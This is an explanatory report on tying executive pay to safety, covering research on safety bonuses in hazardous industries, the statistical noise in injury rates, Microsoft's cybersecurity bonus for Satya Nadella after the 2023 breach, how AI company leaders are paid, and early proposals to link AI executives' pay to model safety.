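Safety bonuses are probably most common in dangerous industries, but this can't be confirmed from the table, since a utility's ESG measure may concern emissions rather than safety. Amid the recent American reaction against ESG, oil and gas companies have dropped the label and many of the goals but kept safety, according to Pearl Meyer (2025), another pay consultancy.

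The weights given to safety in executive bonuses are mostly small. Hodgson and Jones report in *What Companies Reward* that all non-financial measures together make up more than a third of the weight in annual bonuses at energy companies and utilities, and about 30% in the S&P 500. Safety is only part of that. Meridian put the typical weight of ESG measures at 5% to 15%, and WTW's worldwide median for a single ESG measure was 5%, according to Mondaq's *Organizations shift focus on ESG executive incentive metrics from prevalence to quality*. For a US chief executive with the median bonus of $2.5 million, 5% is $125,000, which is less than 1% of median total pay. The weights of 25% at Transocean and 60% at PG&E were unusually high.

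*Incentives on responsible business practices and sustainability remain as ESG reframing continues* (Summers, Kuk and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10% of North American companies put ESG measures into the larger long-term awards, compared with 70% of European companies, up from 22% in 2020.

Summers and colleagues also found that ESG measures in North American annual bonuses paid an average of 128% of target, while financial measures paid 109%. On a $300,000 safety bonus, that difference would be $57,000. Boards may be setting easy targets, scoring generously or choosing measures on which their companies already do well. Social and governance measures, which boards more often assess by judgment, paid more than environmental ones, which are more often numerical. Safety counts as a social measure but usually has a numerical target, so its average payout could be higher or lower than 128%.

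### What managers say about bonuses

Maslen and Hopkins (2014), in *Do incentives work?*, give a reason why a bonus of $125,000 might influence even someone who earns $16.5 million. The two sociologists used interviews, observation and company documents to study how far incentives influenced senior managers' daily decisions at 11 companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining.

They concluded that bonuses do change priorities and behaviour, despite discomfort with the idea that money might influence a safety decision. They think money is only part of the reason, because a bonus also signals approval and recognises a manager's valuable contribution. In *Paying Bonuses for Safety*, a conference paper from the same year, they add the need to belong as another reason. They contrast this with the assumption in standard economics that people calculate their own financial interest.

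If Maslen and Hopkins are right, the size of a safety bonus matters less than whether the company has one and what it measures. A manager who gets bonuses for output and for low injury rates would learn that the company values both, and may infer that preventing explosions is someone else's job. Maslen and Hopkins note that companies had historically left major accident risk out of their incentive schemes. They recommend that any company that uses bonuses to improve financial results also use them for safety, especially for preventing major accidents, but they don't argue that a company without bonuses needs to introduce one for safety.

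Following this advice requires a good measure of process safety. Hopkins and Maslen developed their work into a 2015 book, *Risky Rewards*. In a comment on the book, Judith Hackitt, then chair of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, wrote that hazardous industries still had "a very long way to go" in developing meaningful indicators of process safety. She also saw a conflict between process safety, which is a long-term matter, and managers' pay, which almost inevitably focuses on the short term.

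The main weakness of this research is that it examines motives and priorities, not accidents. Managers may not know how much a bonus influences them, and some will be reluctant to admit that it does. The pipeline industry also provided funding and other help, although the conclusion is not obviously favorable to it.

If managers mainly want approval, a poorly chosen target can also mislead them even when very little money depends on it. PG&E's staff, for instance, kept hiding late tickets even after the tickets stopped affecting bonuses.

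Workers seem to value recognition too. For *Practices, preferences, and understandings of rewarding to improve safety in high-risk industries*, Houette and Mueller-Hirth (2022) interviewed 41 people at eight sites of one oil and gas services company in Oman, Malaysia and Mexico. Employees valued symbolic recognition and signs that the company cared about them. Migrant workers in the Middle East wanted certificates that would help them find their next job, and staff in Mexico who feared the sale of their site wanted training. A company employee was present at every site, which may have made people less willing to criticise the scheme.

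It is less clear whether rewards for workers reduce accidents. Houette and Mueller-Hirth cite a 1989 review of schemes that encourage safe behaviour. In every study it covered, incentives improved safety or reduced accidents, at least for a short time. Rewards for low injury rates have less support. In 2012 SHRM, an association of human resources managers, reported that when employers objected to US regulators' policy on such rewards, the regulators had asked them for studies showing that the rewards improve safety, but none had supplied any.

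### Injuries at companies with safety terms in executives' pay

A more direct test is to compare injuries at companies with and without safety terms in their executives' contracts. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper for an accounting conference in January 2022, did this and found fewer injuries at companies with such terms. The abstract does not give the size of the difference, so it could be trivial or large.

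Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because companies choose whether to adopt these terms:

- A board may adopt them after a bad run of accidents, as Boeing's did. This makes the terms look worse than they are, since companies that have them start with poor records.
- A board that already takes safety seriously may adopt them along with better training and equipment. The terms then get credit for the training and equipment.
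- Executives or their staff may respond by recording fewer injuries, as happened at Edison.

If only the first applied, the real benefit would be larger than the comparison suggests. The other two could produce the whole result even if the terms did nothing. Researchers could partly deal with the first two by following the same companies before and after they adopt safety terms, alongside similar companies that do not. To deal with underreporting, they would need to use a different measure, such as deaths, hospital records or violations that inspectors find. If recordable injuries fell but hospital admissions did not, that would suggest the bonus had changed how injuries were recorded.

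However, deaths are too rare at most individual companies to show an effect. A company that averages one death every two years has a 61% chance of having none in a given year. A researcher would need data from hundreds of companies over many years to detect even a substantial improvement. Explosions and blowouts are even rarer.

### Effects of the rest of an executive's pay

The same conference paper reports more injuries where executives' bonuses were more sensitive to performance, and where executives gained more from larger swings in the share price in either direction. It reports fewer injuries where executives' wealth moved more closely with the share price.

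Options create this last incentive. Suppose an executive holds an option to buy a share for $100. The option is worthless whether the share price ends at $80 or $50, but it is worth $50 if the price ends at $150. The executive can therefore gain from a gamble that is as likely to lose shareholders $50 a share as to make them $50. Saving money on safety can be a gamble of this kind, because it usually raises profit a little and occasionally leads to a disaster.

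*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) studied this incentive using workplace violations instead of injuries. Companies whose chief executives gained more from volatility had more violations, and more serious ones. To test whether pay was the cause, the researchers used a 2005 accounting change that forced US companies to count stock-based pay as an expense, which led companies to grant fewer options for a reason unrelated to their safety records. This test gives better evidence than a simple comparison, though recorded violations still depend on what regulators find.

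However, the accounting change also affected other employees' options. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* used the same event and found that options for ordinary employees lead to lower injury rates, apparently because these employees stay longer and cooperate more. The 2005 change may therefore have improved safety by reducing executives' options while worsening it by reducing other employees' options, so a study of either effect has to separate the two.

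Pressure to meet profit targets also appears to affect safety. The accounting researchers Caskey and Ozel compared US injury records with stock analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The researchers suggested that managers might increase workloads, speed up the work or cut safety spending to reach the forecast, EHS Today reported in *Financial Goals Directly Impact Employee Safety*. The pattern was stronger where there were fewer unions. The finding fits what miners said about Massey's demands for production, but companies close to a profit target may also differ from others in other ways.

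These findings suggest that other incentives in the same contract can outweigh a small safety bonus. A board that adds a 5% safety measure but also grants a large package of stock options may, on balance, give its chief executive a stronger reason to take risks.

Results in this field can also contradict each other. The conference paper found that injuries rose when companies moved to boards with a majority of independent directors, who have no close ties to management. These companies also became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang studied the change to independent boards under stock exchange rules from the same period and found that safety improved, Legal Dive reported. They argue in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) that independent directors protect their reputations, since safety improved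 more where lawsuits were more likely and press coverage was heavier. Because two studies of nearly the same reform reached opposite results, a single unreplicated result on safety bonuses deserves little confidence.

### Pay for social and environmental goals

More researchers have studied pay tied to the broader group of ESG measures, and their results are somewhat encouraging. *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019) examined S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013 and found that those that tied executives' pay to social and environmental criteria later had lower emissions, more environmental patents and higher market values. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023) examined listed companies around the world and found that ESG performance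 improved after companies adopted such pay, but financial performance did not.

Both studies have the adoption problem described above, since a company that has decided to cut its emissions may change its pay plan at the same time. ESG ratings are also a problem because some rating firms give a company credit simply for linking pay to ESG. Emissions are a better outcome to measure, but a company can plan to cut them steadily, which it can't do with explosions, so a bonus could work well for carbon and still do little to prevent rare accidents.

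Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) were much more critical in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, which examined the pay plans of the S&P 100 companies. They found that companies usually rewarded a few narrow aspects of ESG, which could draw executives' attention away from equally important ones (the multitask problem). In most cases outsiders could not tell whether the goals were demanding, so the measures might simply raise executives' pay. The 128% average payout that Summers and colleagues found three years later is consistent with this criticism.

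Hodgson and Jones reply that financial measures are not necessarily more rigorous, because companies often adjust their profits before calculating bonuses. The earlier cases of Massey and PG&E support this, since both companies left some costs out of the profits they used to calculate executives' pay. Hodgson and Jones therefore want boards to judge any measure by whether it is objective, material to the business and clearly disclosed.

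By that standard, safety measures have an advantage over vaguer goals such as a better culture, because US law defines a recordable injury and API defines a Tier 1 event. But a clear definition does not guarantee an honest count, as Edison and Shaw showed, and even an honest count may be a poor measure of one year's performance.

### How much of an injury rate is luck

Suppose a company has 10 recordable injuries in 2 million hours of work, or about 1,000 full-time employees for a year. Its TRIR is

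10 × 200,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 1.0

Workers might easily have had 8 or 13 injuries doing the same work with the same precautions. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, explain how to calculate the range that chance allows. They treat each hour as a trial with a tiny, constant chance of injury, so that the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events. When the number of hours is large, their formula for a 95% range simplifies to

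injuries + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(injuries + 0.96)

For 10 injuries, this gives a range of 5.4 to 18.4. The company worked ten times 200,000 hours, so dividing the range by ten gives the plausible range for its underlying TRIR, 0.54 to 1.84.

Now suppose that the board pays a safety bonus of $300,000 if TRIR is 0.9 or lower, which means nine injuries or fewer. Under the same Poisson model, the chances of earning it are:

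| Change in the real risk | Average injuries per year | Chance of earning the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more dangerous | 12 | 24% |
| No change | 10 | 46% |
| 10% safer | 9 | 59% |
| 20% safer | 8 | 72% |
| 50% safer | 5 | 97% |

An executive who changes nothing earns the $300,000 bonus in almost half of all years. Making the company 10% safer raises the chance of earning it by only 13 percentage points, which is worth about $39,000 on average. An executive who lets the company become 20% more dangerous still earns the bonus in about one year out of four.

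Leaving one injury out of the record raises the executive's chance of a bonus from 46% to 58%, because the company can have ten injuries and still report nine. Making the company 10% safer would raise the chance only slightly more. That improvement might take a year of work and new equipment, while omitting an injury might take only a lenient decision about whether a cut needed stitches.

Injury rates vary less by chance at larger companies, but often still enough to change bonuses substantially. Transocean had about 149 recordable injuries in 2010. Allowing for chance, the range for that count is 127 to 175, or a TRIR of roughly 0.63 to 0.87. On Transocean's payment scale, a TRIR of 0.87 would have earned a little over half of the target amount for that measure, and a TRIR of 0.63 about 170% of it. The fall from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.74 in 2010, which was part of the "best year" claim, could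 easily have happened by chance.

Massey's published injury rate for 2008 also implies about 149 injuries, though more serious ones. Its bonus plan paid the maximum if injuries fell by three, even though the number could easily rise or fall by 20 by chance alone.

Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a company with a TRIR of 1.0 would need about 300 million hours of work to estimate its rate to within 0.05. That is roughly a year's work for 150,000 full-time employees, yet companies commonly report the rate to two decimal places.

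They also tested their argument on 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They built models that predicted each company's TRIR from its history, and concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation was random. A company's past rate was a reasonable guide to its future rate only with at least 100 months of data. They advise companies not to use TRIR as the primary safety measure for incentives, and warn that companies that use it to evaluate performance are probably "rewarding nothing more than random variation".

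The conclusion is a little too strong for the largest companies. The 96% to 98% figure comes from monthly rates, which vary more than yearly ones, and a company with thousands of injuries a year could detect a 10% improvement. Precautions could also still make a difference to injuries despite this figure, just as a coin that lands on heads 60% of the time is biased even though ten tosses will often fail to reveal it. On the other hand, the Poisson model assumes that injuries are independent, but some accidents injure several people at once, so the true range is wider than the formula suggests.

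### Injury rates and deaths

Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between TRIR and deaths at the ten companies. This contradicts a belief in the safety profession that goes back to the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich. He held that minor and serious injuries occur in fixed proportions and have the same causes, so preventing the minor ones would also prevent deaths. Many defenders of TRIR bonuses rely on some version of this belief.

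The finding is not conclusive, because ten companies would have had few deaths to analyse, and the analysis could easily have missed a weak association. But national figures, which include thousands of deaths a year, are consistent with it. Martin (2026), in *What Directors Get Wrong About Workplace Safety*, reports that the US recordable rate fell 27% between 2013 and 2023, from 3.3 to 2.4 per 100 workers, while the rate of preventable deaths at work went from 2.9 to 3.0 per 100,000 workers. Underreporting may account for part of the fall in recordable injuries, and people may also have moved into different kinds of jobs, but neither would make TRIR a better guide to deaths.

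### Steadier measures for a bonus

A board that wants to keep TRIR can average it over several years. With 30 injuries in three years instead of 10 in one, the range for the invented company narrows from 0.54–1.84 to about 0.70–1.43, which is still too wide to justify different payments for 0.9 and 1.1. A three-year average would suit long-term awards, where few US companies now use safety measures. A board could also change the payment only for results outside the range expected from chance. The measure would then have no effect in most years, which is fair because one year's rate provides little information.

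Measures of precautions can be much more precise because there is far more to count. *Alternatives to TRIR*, from the Construction Safety Research Alliance, lists the high-energy control assessment, which Hallowell helped develop there, as one replacement. Observers look for hazards with enough energy to kill, such as a suspended load or a live cable, and record whether a direct safeguard is in place. If they check 1,000 such hazards chosen at random and find safeguards on 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a rise to 90% the next year would be very unlikely to be luck.

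Martin, who heads the National Safety Council, a US charity, wants boards to base pay on measures of this kind. After a serious accident, she wants boards to review whether managers knew about the risk and failed to control it, and to reflect the answer in performance assessments.

A precise measure can still be gamed. An observer can choose an easy day, overlook an awkward hazard or count a warning sign as a safeguard, and a thousand lenient checks will give a precise but inaccurate result. Someone who does not work for the managers concerned should choose the sites, and outside inspectors should repeat some of the checks without warning.

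## Microsoft's security bonus and how AI companies pay their leaders now

A software company has few injuries to count, and the rare disasters it most needs to prevent include break-ins by hackers. Microsoft, which sells AI systems and the computing power to run them, began to tie executives' bonuses to cybersecurity after a serious breach. Security has a 10% weight in the annual bonus of its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and no weight in his much larger share awards. The measure also does not cover whether an AI model itself behaves dangerously.

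### The 2023 breach and the government's review

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's cloud service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016, which let them forge the digital passes that show a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw it also worked for government accounts. The State Department, one of the victims, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

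The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, reported in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach. It judged the company's security culture inadequate and urged Nadella and the board of directors to publish a plan for reform with a timetable. At the time, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. The company had failed to retire the old key, a lapse much like an overdue inspection in process safety.

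Microsoft started a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. It expanded the programme in May 2024 and announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on security.

### Nadella's smaller bonus for fiscal 2024

Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June, so fiscal 2024 covered both the disclosure of the breach and the review board's report. The bonus plan for that year had no security category. Financial results had a 70% weight, and the other 30% depended on the directors' assessment of strategy, customers and culture. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024) gives the scores, which produce this result on a target bonus of $7.5 million:

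(70% × 138.08%) + (30% × 151.67%) = 142.16%, or $10.66 million

Nadella would therefore have earned well above target under the formula for the year in which a government panel condemned Microsoft's security. The directors scored him at 150% for product and strategy, partly for "reaffirming security as the top priority above all else".

Nadella asked the board to pay him less, to reflect his personal accountability for the speed of the security changes. The board agreed and paid $5.2 million, though it did not explain how it arrived at that figure. The cut of $5.46 million was 51% of the bonus, but a much smaller share of the $84.6 million he would otherwise have received in total:

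$5.46 million ÷ $84.6 million = 6.5%

That is close to the 6% that Edison's chief executive lost after the Eaton fire and well above the 1.7% that Transocean's chief executive lost after Macondo. Nadella's total pay still rose by 63%, from $48.5 million to $79.1 million.

| Fiscal year | Bonus under the formula | Bonus paid | Share awards as reported | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $6.4 million | $6.4 million | $39.2 million | $48.5 million |
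| 2024 | $10.7 million | $5.2 million | $71.2 million | $79.1 million |
| 2025 | $9.6 million | $9.6 million | $84.2 million | $96.5 million |

The 63% rise is a little misleading, because the board had not raised his pay. The target value of his yearly share award stayed at $50 million. Accounting rules require Microsoft to value parts of three years' awards when it sets each year's performance targets, so the reported amount rises with the share price. But his shares did gain value. Microsoft's shareholders earned a 32% return in fiscal 2024, so the breach and the criticism did not cost him much through his shares either.

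The board reduced only Nadella's bonus. Amy Hood, the finance chief, received her full formula bonus of $3.6 million, 59% more than the year before, and the three other executives in the proxy statement also received their full bonuses. The board agreed to the cut while praising Nadella's "exceptional leadership". A voluntary cut sets an example, but it leaves other executives unsure whether they will lose pay after the next breach, and how much.

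### How the board scored security in fiscal 2025

For fiscal 2025, Microsoft combined two of the old categories and added one for security. The security category had a weight of 10% for Nadella and about 17% for the other named executives. The last column of the table is derived from Nadella's scores in Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025).

| Measure | Weight | Target | Result | Score | Bonus earned |
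|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, adjusted | 35% | $290.64 billion | $289.18 billion | 95.81% | $2.52 million |
| Operating income, adjusted | 35% | $122.75 billion | $128.84 billion | 138.18% | $3.63 million |
| Security | 10% | None published | Directors' judgment | 140% | $1.05 million |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | None published | Directors' judgment | 160% | $1.20 million |
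| Culture | 10% | None published | Directors' judgment | 155% | $1.16 million |
| Total | 100% | | | 127.40% | $9.56 million |

Nadella earned $1.05 million for security, or 1.1% of his total pay of $96.5 million. If the directors had scored security at zero, his bonus would still have been $8.5 million, more than his target.

The new category did not change Nadella's average score on the part of the bonus that the directors judge, which was 151.67% in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. The directors gave him 150%, 160% and 145% for the three old categories in 2024, and 140%, 160% and 155% for the new ones in 2025. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a board can add a safety measure without putting more of an executive's pay at risk.

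### Whether outsiders can check the score

Anyone with a calculator can check the financial scores. Microsoft publishes the lowest revenue that earns anything ($273.20 billion), the target and the result. The published scores imply that the lowest level pays 50% and the target pays 100%, so the revenue score is

50% + 50% × (289.18 − 273.20) ÷ (290.64 − 273.20) = 95.81%

This matches Microsoft's figure exactly. The same method works for operating income. Microsoft adjusts both figures before it uses them, but it explains the adjustments and gives their size.

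No such check is possible for the security score, because Microsoft published neither a target nor a scale. The proxy statement lists themes that the directors may have considered, such as reducing risks and a "security mindset culture". It then gives five reasons for the 140%:

- Nadella led the Secure Future Initiative, to which Microsoft devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers.
- The company made "quantifiable progress" in all six areas of the initiative.
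- Microsoft improved its work with customers and started a security programme with European governments.
- It worked with government leaders on responses to cyber threats.
- It helped more non-profit organisations with security, including over 700 rural hospitals in the United States.

The first reason describes effort, and the last three mostly concern help for other organisations. Only the second is about how secure Microsoft's own systems had become, and the statement does not quantify the progress. It omits how many breaches Microsoft had that year, how serious they were and how quickly staff found them. An outsider can't tell whether these reasons should have earned 140%, 100% or 60%.

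The directors also relied partly on people with an interest in the result. For the judged part of the bonus, they considered senior executives' views of Nadella's leadership and his own evaluation of his and the company's performance. For the other four executives in the statement, Microsoft publishes only an average across the three judged categories, so outsiders cannot see their security scores. The security category covers the whole senior leadership team, but most members' pay is not public.

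There is a reasonable case for using judgment. A bonus for fewer recorded security flaws would discourage staff from looking for them, just as a bonus for fewer incident reports would discourage pilots from reporting mistakes. A count of breaches would give the theft of a signing key the same weight as the theft of one password. Publishing a detailed list of unfinished security work might also help attackers.

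Microsoft could still publish a few targets after the year has ended. For example, it could report what share of its old keys it planned to retire and what share it retired. Microsoft already publishes separate progress reports on cybersecurity, so the directors could choose measures from those and have an outside auditor confirm the results.

### Security compared with the share awards

The share awards give Nadella a far stronger incentive to pursue growth. His target pay for fiscal 2025 was $60 million, made up of $2.5 million in salary, a $7.5 million bonus and $50 million in shares. The number of shares he receives depends on revenue growth in four parts of the business, and then on how Microsoft's shareholder return compares with that of other large companies. Each year's growth results determine a third of each of three overlapping awards, and those thirds add up to $50 million at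 target.

| What the pay depends on | Weight | Amount at target |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Azure, the cloud computing business | 35% of the shares | $17.5 million |
| Growth of other cloud services | 35% of the shares | $17.5 million |
| Growth of consumer services | 15% of the shares | $7.5 million |
| Growth of Xbox content and services | 15% of the shares | $7.5 million |
| Security | 10% of the cash bonus | $0.75 million |

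Xbox games and subscriptions therefore counted for ten times as much of Nadella's target pay as security, which Microsoft calls its top priority. Azure counted for 23 times as much as security.

Azure's revenue grew by 34.58% under the plan's definition, against a target of 36.76%. On the published scale, one more percentage point would have earned Nadella about $1.16 million in shares, more than he earned for the whole year's work on security. That figure uses the shares' target value, before the adjustment for shareholder return.

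This is the multitask problem again, because time engineers spend on old login systems is time they can't spend on new cloud products. Maslen and Hopkins would argue that the approval attached to a bonus matters more than the amount, and the security category does at least make security part of every senior leader's yearly review. If they are right, Nadella's public request for a smaller bonus probably did more than the category, since it showed employees that the chief executive accepted blame.

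Microsoft requires Nadella to own shares worth 15 times his salary, or $37.5 million. A 2% fall in the share price would take $750,000 off that holding, as much as his target bonus for security. A breach that drove customers away could easily cause such a fall, but the strong return in fiscal 2024 shows that even a very embarrassing breach may not lower the share price that much.

Microsoft can reclaim incentive pay if it restates its accounts, or if an executive committed, knew of or deliberately ignored a significant legal or compliance violation. Unlike PG&E's policy, this covers executives who deliberately ignore violations. But a security breach caused by an old key and a software flaw would probably not count unless someone could show that an executive had knowingly left a legal duty unmet.

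### Fiscal 2026

Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, reported that Microsoft filed its next proxy statement on 21 October 2026. Nadella's total pay fell by about 6% to $90.6 million, and shareholders will vote on it on 8 December. A 5% fall in Xbox content revenue lowered his cash bonus, according to the news site The Information, cited by Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* adds that gaming was the only division to miss its targets.

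That explanation does not quite fit the fiscal 2025 plan. Under that plan, Xbox had its own measure only in the share awards and affected the cash bonus only as a small part of total revenue. Either Microsoft changed the plan for 2026 or the press reports confused the cash bonus with the share awards.

Security can't explain most of the $5.9 million fall in Nadella's total pay. If the security category kept its 10% weight and his target bonus stayed the same, even a score of zero would have reduced his pay by only $1.05 million from the year before. News coverage focused on video games, which is fair given how little of his pay depends on security.

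### Pay at other AI companies

Private companies don't have to publish proxy statements, although a company that wants to list its shares must first file a document disclosing similar information about pay. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI developers while they were private, so outsiders have had only limited information about their leaders' pay.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received about $76,000 in 2023, according to the tax return of the non-profit that controls the company. He told the US Senate that year that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and the company's restructuring in October 2025 did not give him any. A typical safety bonus would put little money at stake, since 20% of a bonus on that salary would be a few thousand dollars. But Altman has other financial interests, including investments in companies that do business with OpenAI.

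The main financial interest of Anthropic's founders is their shares. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that he and the other founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they honor the pledge, they will keep only a fifth of what they gain from a rise in the company's value. The rise could still influence them, because it would let them give more to causes they care about.

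Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 from Meta and receives no bonus or share awards, so a pay committee has no bonus to reduce. The company reported total pay of $27 million for him in 2024, mostly for his personal security. He owns about 13% of Meta's shares and controls a majority of the votes, so he can outvote shareholders who want him to have a bonus.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has paid Sundar Pichai mainly through large share awards every three years. His reported pay was $226 million in 2022, when he received one, and $8.8 million in 2023. Part of the 2022 award depended on how Alphabet's shareholder return compared with that of other large companies, and the rest on his staying in the job. Neither part had a safety condition.

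Elon Musk's pay plan at Tesla, which shareholders approved in November 2025, is the largest of all. If he meets every goal, he would receive 423.7 million shares worth about $1 trillion. The goals include a market value of $8.5 trillion, a million driverless taxis in service and a million humanoid robots delivered. None concerns how often the taxis crash or whether the robots injure anyone. Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and his large shareholding in SpaceX gives him another financial interest in growth.

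| Leader | Main financial interest | Safety measure in the pay described |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Share awards tied to revenue growth | Cybersecurity, 10% of the bonus |
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | Share awards (2022 terms) | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13% of the company | None, as he has no bonus |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Investments outside OpenAI | None public |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Founder's shares, most of them pledged to charity | None public |
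| Elon Musk, Tesla | Existing shares and the 2025 award | None |

For founders such as Zuckerberg and Musk, the incentives come from ownership, which no pay committee sets. An owner with shares worth billions would lose a great deal if a disaster ruined the company. But the owner would also gain a great deal if a risky product succeeded, and because shares can't fall below zero, would lose nothing more once the harm to other people exceeded the company's value.

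Other companies' pay practices also influence what a board considers normal. Microsoft's committee compares the company's executive pay with that of 13 technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and says Microsoft competes with them for executives. A board that made half of its chief executive's pay depend on safety might have to offer more money to keep them.

### AI goals in bonus plans

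Some companies outside the AI industry have begun to reward executives for work on AI, but mostly for using more of it. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026 and found that only 58 companies, or 2%, included AI in executives' incentives (Haggerty, *AI in Incentive Plans*).

| How AI enters the incentives | Share of the 58 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
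| A separate AI measure | 12% | 7 |
| Part of a broader technology or transformation goal | 60% | 35 |
| Part of an executive's individual assessment | 28% | 16 |

Most of the 58 reward adopting AI and building skills and systems, and only a few tie pay to revenue or profit from AI. One industrial company replaced the ESG part of its annual bonus with a measure of how widely its staff use AI, weighted at about 5%. Such a swap could remove a worker safety measure, though Haggerty does not report what this company's ESG measure covered.

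Adoption is easy to count and to game. Haggerty warns that a bonus for deployment may reward an executive for installing tools that nobody seriously uses. It could also reward installing a tool before anyone has tested it properly. An executive would miss the target by delaying a launch for three months to fix a fault, but would earn the bonus by launching on time, even if the fault caused harm the following year.

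Microsoft's assessment of Nadella has the same emphasis. In fiscal 2025 the directors praised him for passing 100 million monthly users of the company's Copilot AI apps and for launching a platform that helps customers build AI systems. They mentioned responsible AI once, under culture, crediting him with promoting "responsible AI innovation and diffusion". Diffusion means getting more people to use the technology, so this phrase is also partly about growth.

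Haggerty points out that companies that leave AI out of their bonus plans may still reward executives for it, because successful AI projects raise profits. Harm lowers those bonuses only when the company itself has to pay for it, as Boeing eventually did when it could not deliver aircraft. If an AI system injures people who can't trace the injury to its maker, profits and bonuses stay the same.

A few plans mention precautions. One company gave an executive the personal goals of writing guidelines for AI use and managing AI's risks, and a financial company included AI governance among the milestones of a multi-year plan. Of Haggerty's examples, these come closest to a safety measure. Writing guidelines is also among the easiest of such goals to meet, since an executive can finish them without anyone following them.

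## Proposals to pay AI executives for safety

Few people have published proposals for tying the pay of AI companies' chief executives to the safety of their models. The closest are a shareholder resolution at Meta about child safety, a line in a European code of practice, and a forum post about how to pay the staff who test models. None is a complete plan with a safety measure, its weight in the pay formula, and a payment date. A board that wanted such a plan would need a measure that the company can't easily improve without making its models safer. It would also have to make pay depend on disasters that may not happen for decades.

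### A shareholder resolution at Meta

Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) argues for a resolution that Meta's shareholders voted on in May 2026. Proxy Impact, a firm that files shareholder resolutions, wanted Meta's pay committee to study whether it could tie senior executives' pay to child safety. Two juries had found against Meta that March, and one ordered it to pay $375 million. Proxy Impact also cited press reports that Meta had loosened the safeguards on its AI chatbots to increase traffic, although staff objected.

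Meta's board replied that its pay programme already supported the company's priorities, and that the pay committee was best placed to design it. Proxy Impact answered that the programme had no measurable condition on child safety. According to the sponsors' statement, which PR Newswire (2026) carried, Meta had just filed a plan that tied hundreds of millions of dollars per executive to growth, with full payment only if Meta's market value reaches $9 trillion by 2031.

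The resolution won 3.4% of the vote. *Meta AGM Results* puts support at 11.1% without Mark Zuckerberg's votes, so it would have failed even without them. By the same method, 87.3% of the other votes favoured a yearly vote on executive pay, so Meta's other shareholders evidently wanted more say over pay. Earlier resolutions on child safety had won up to 59% of the independent vote, so investors may have objected more to the link to pay than to the subject of child safety.

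The sponsors suggested measuring harassment reports, time spent by users and removals of underage accounts. An example in Proxy Impact's paper suggests that the first is risky. After Meta began to encrypt messages on more of its platforms in 2024, its reports of child abuse images fell by 6.9 million in a year. A bonus for fewer reports would have paid executives for making abuse harder to detect. A rise in removals of underage accounts is also ambiguous, because it can mean that Meta enforces its rules better or that more children sign up.

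SHARE (2026), a Canadian investor group, made the milder request that Alphabet's board give its audit committee formal responsibility for overseeing AI. It did not propose changes to pay.

### Regulators and scholars

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. It commits them to promoting a "healthy risk culture" and lists seven examples of what that might include. One is setting incentives for the staff who assess and reduce risks, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. A company could do this by paying evaluators in cash, but it could also choose another method. The passage does not mention chief executives' bonuses.

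Another part of the code is closer to the advice of the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who suggested separating tasks that are easy to measure from tasks that are not. It bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development. This separation would be more effective if the executive's pay did not depend on product growth, but the code leaves that decision to the company.

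In the United States, six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a plan that relies on outside audits, internal controls and a board-level committee, with no announced means of enforcement. California reviews the pay of electric utilities' executives, but its law on advanced AI does not give the state power to review executive pay at AI companies.

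Scholars have written far more about liability and insurance for AI companies than about their executives' pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) identifies the underlying problem. Managers hold their posts for a few years and investors watch quarterly results, so neither has much reason to spend money on preventing an accident that might happen in 30 years. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes insurance as the remedy, because premiums make a company pay for a distant risk now. The idea would also suit a bonus plan. If an insurer charged more after a reckless release, a board could take the increase out of executives' pay without waiting for a disaster. For now this is mostly theoretical, since standard policies exclude many catastrophic losses.

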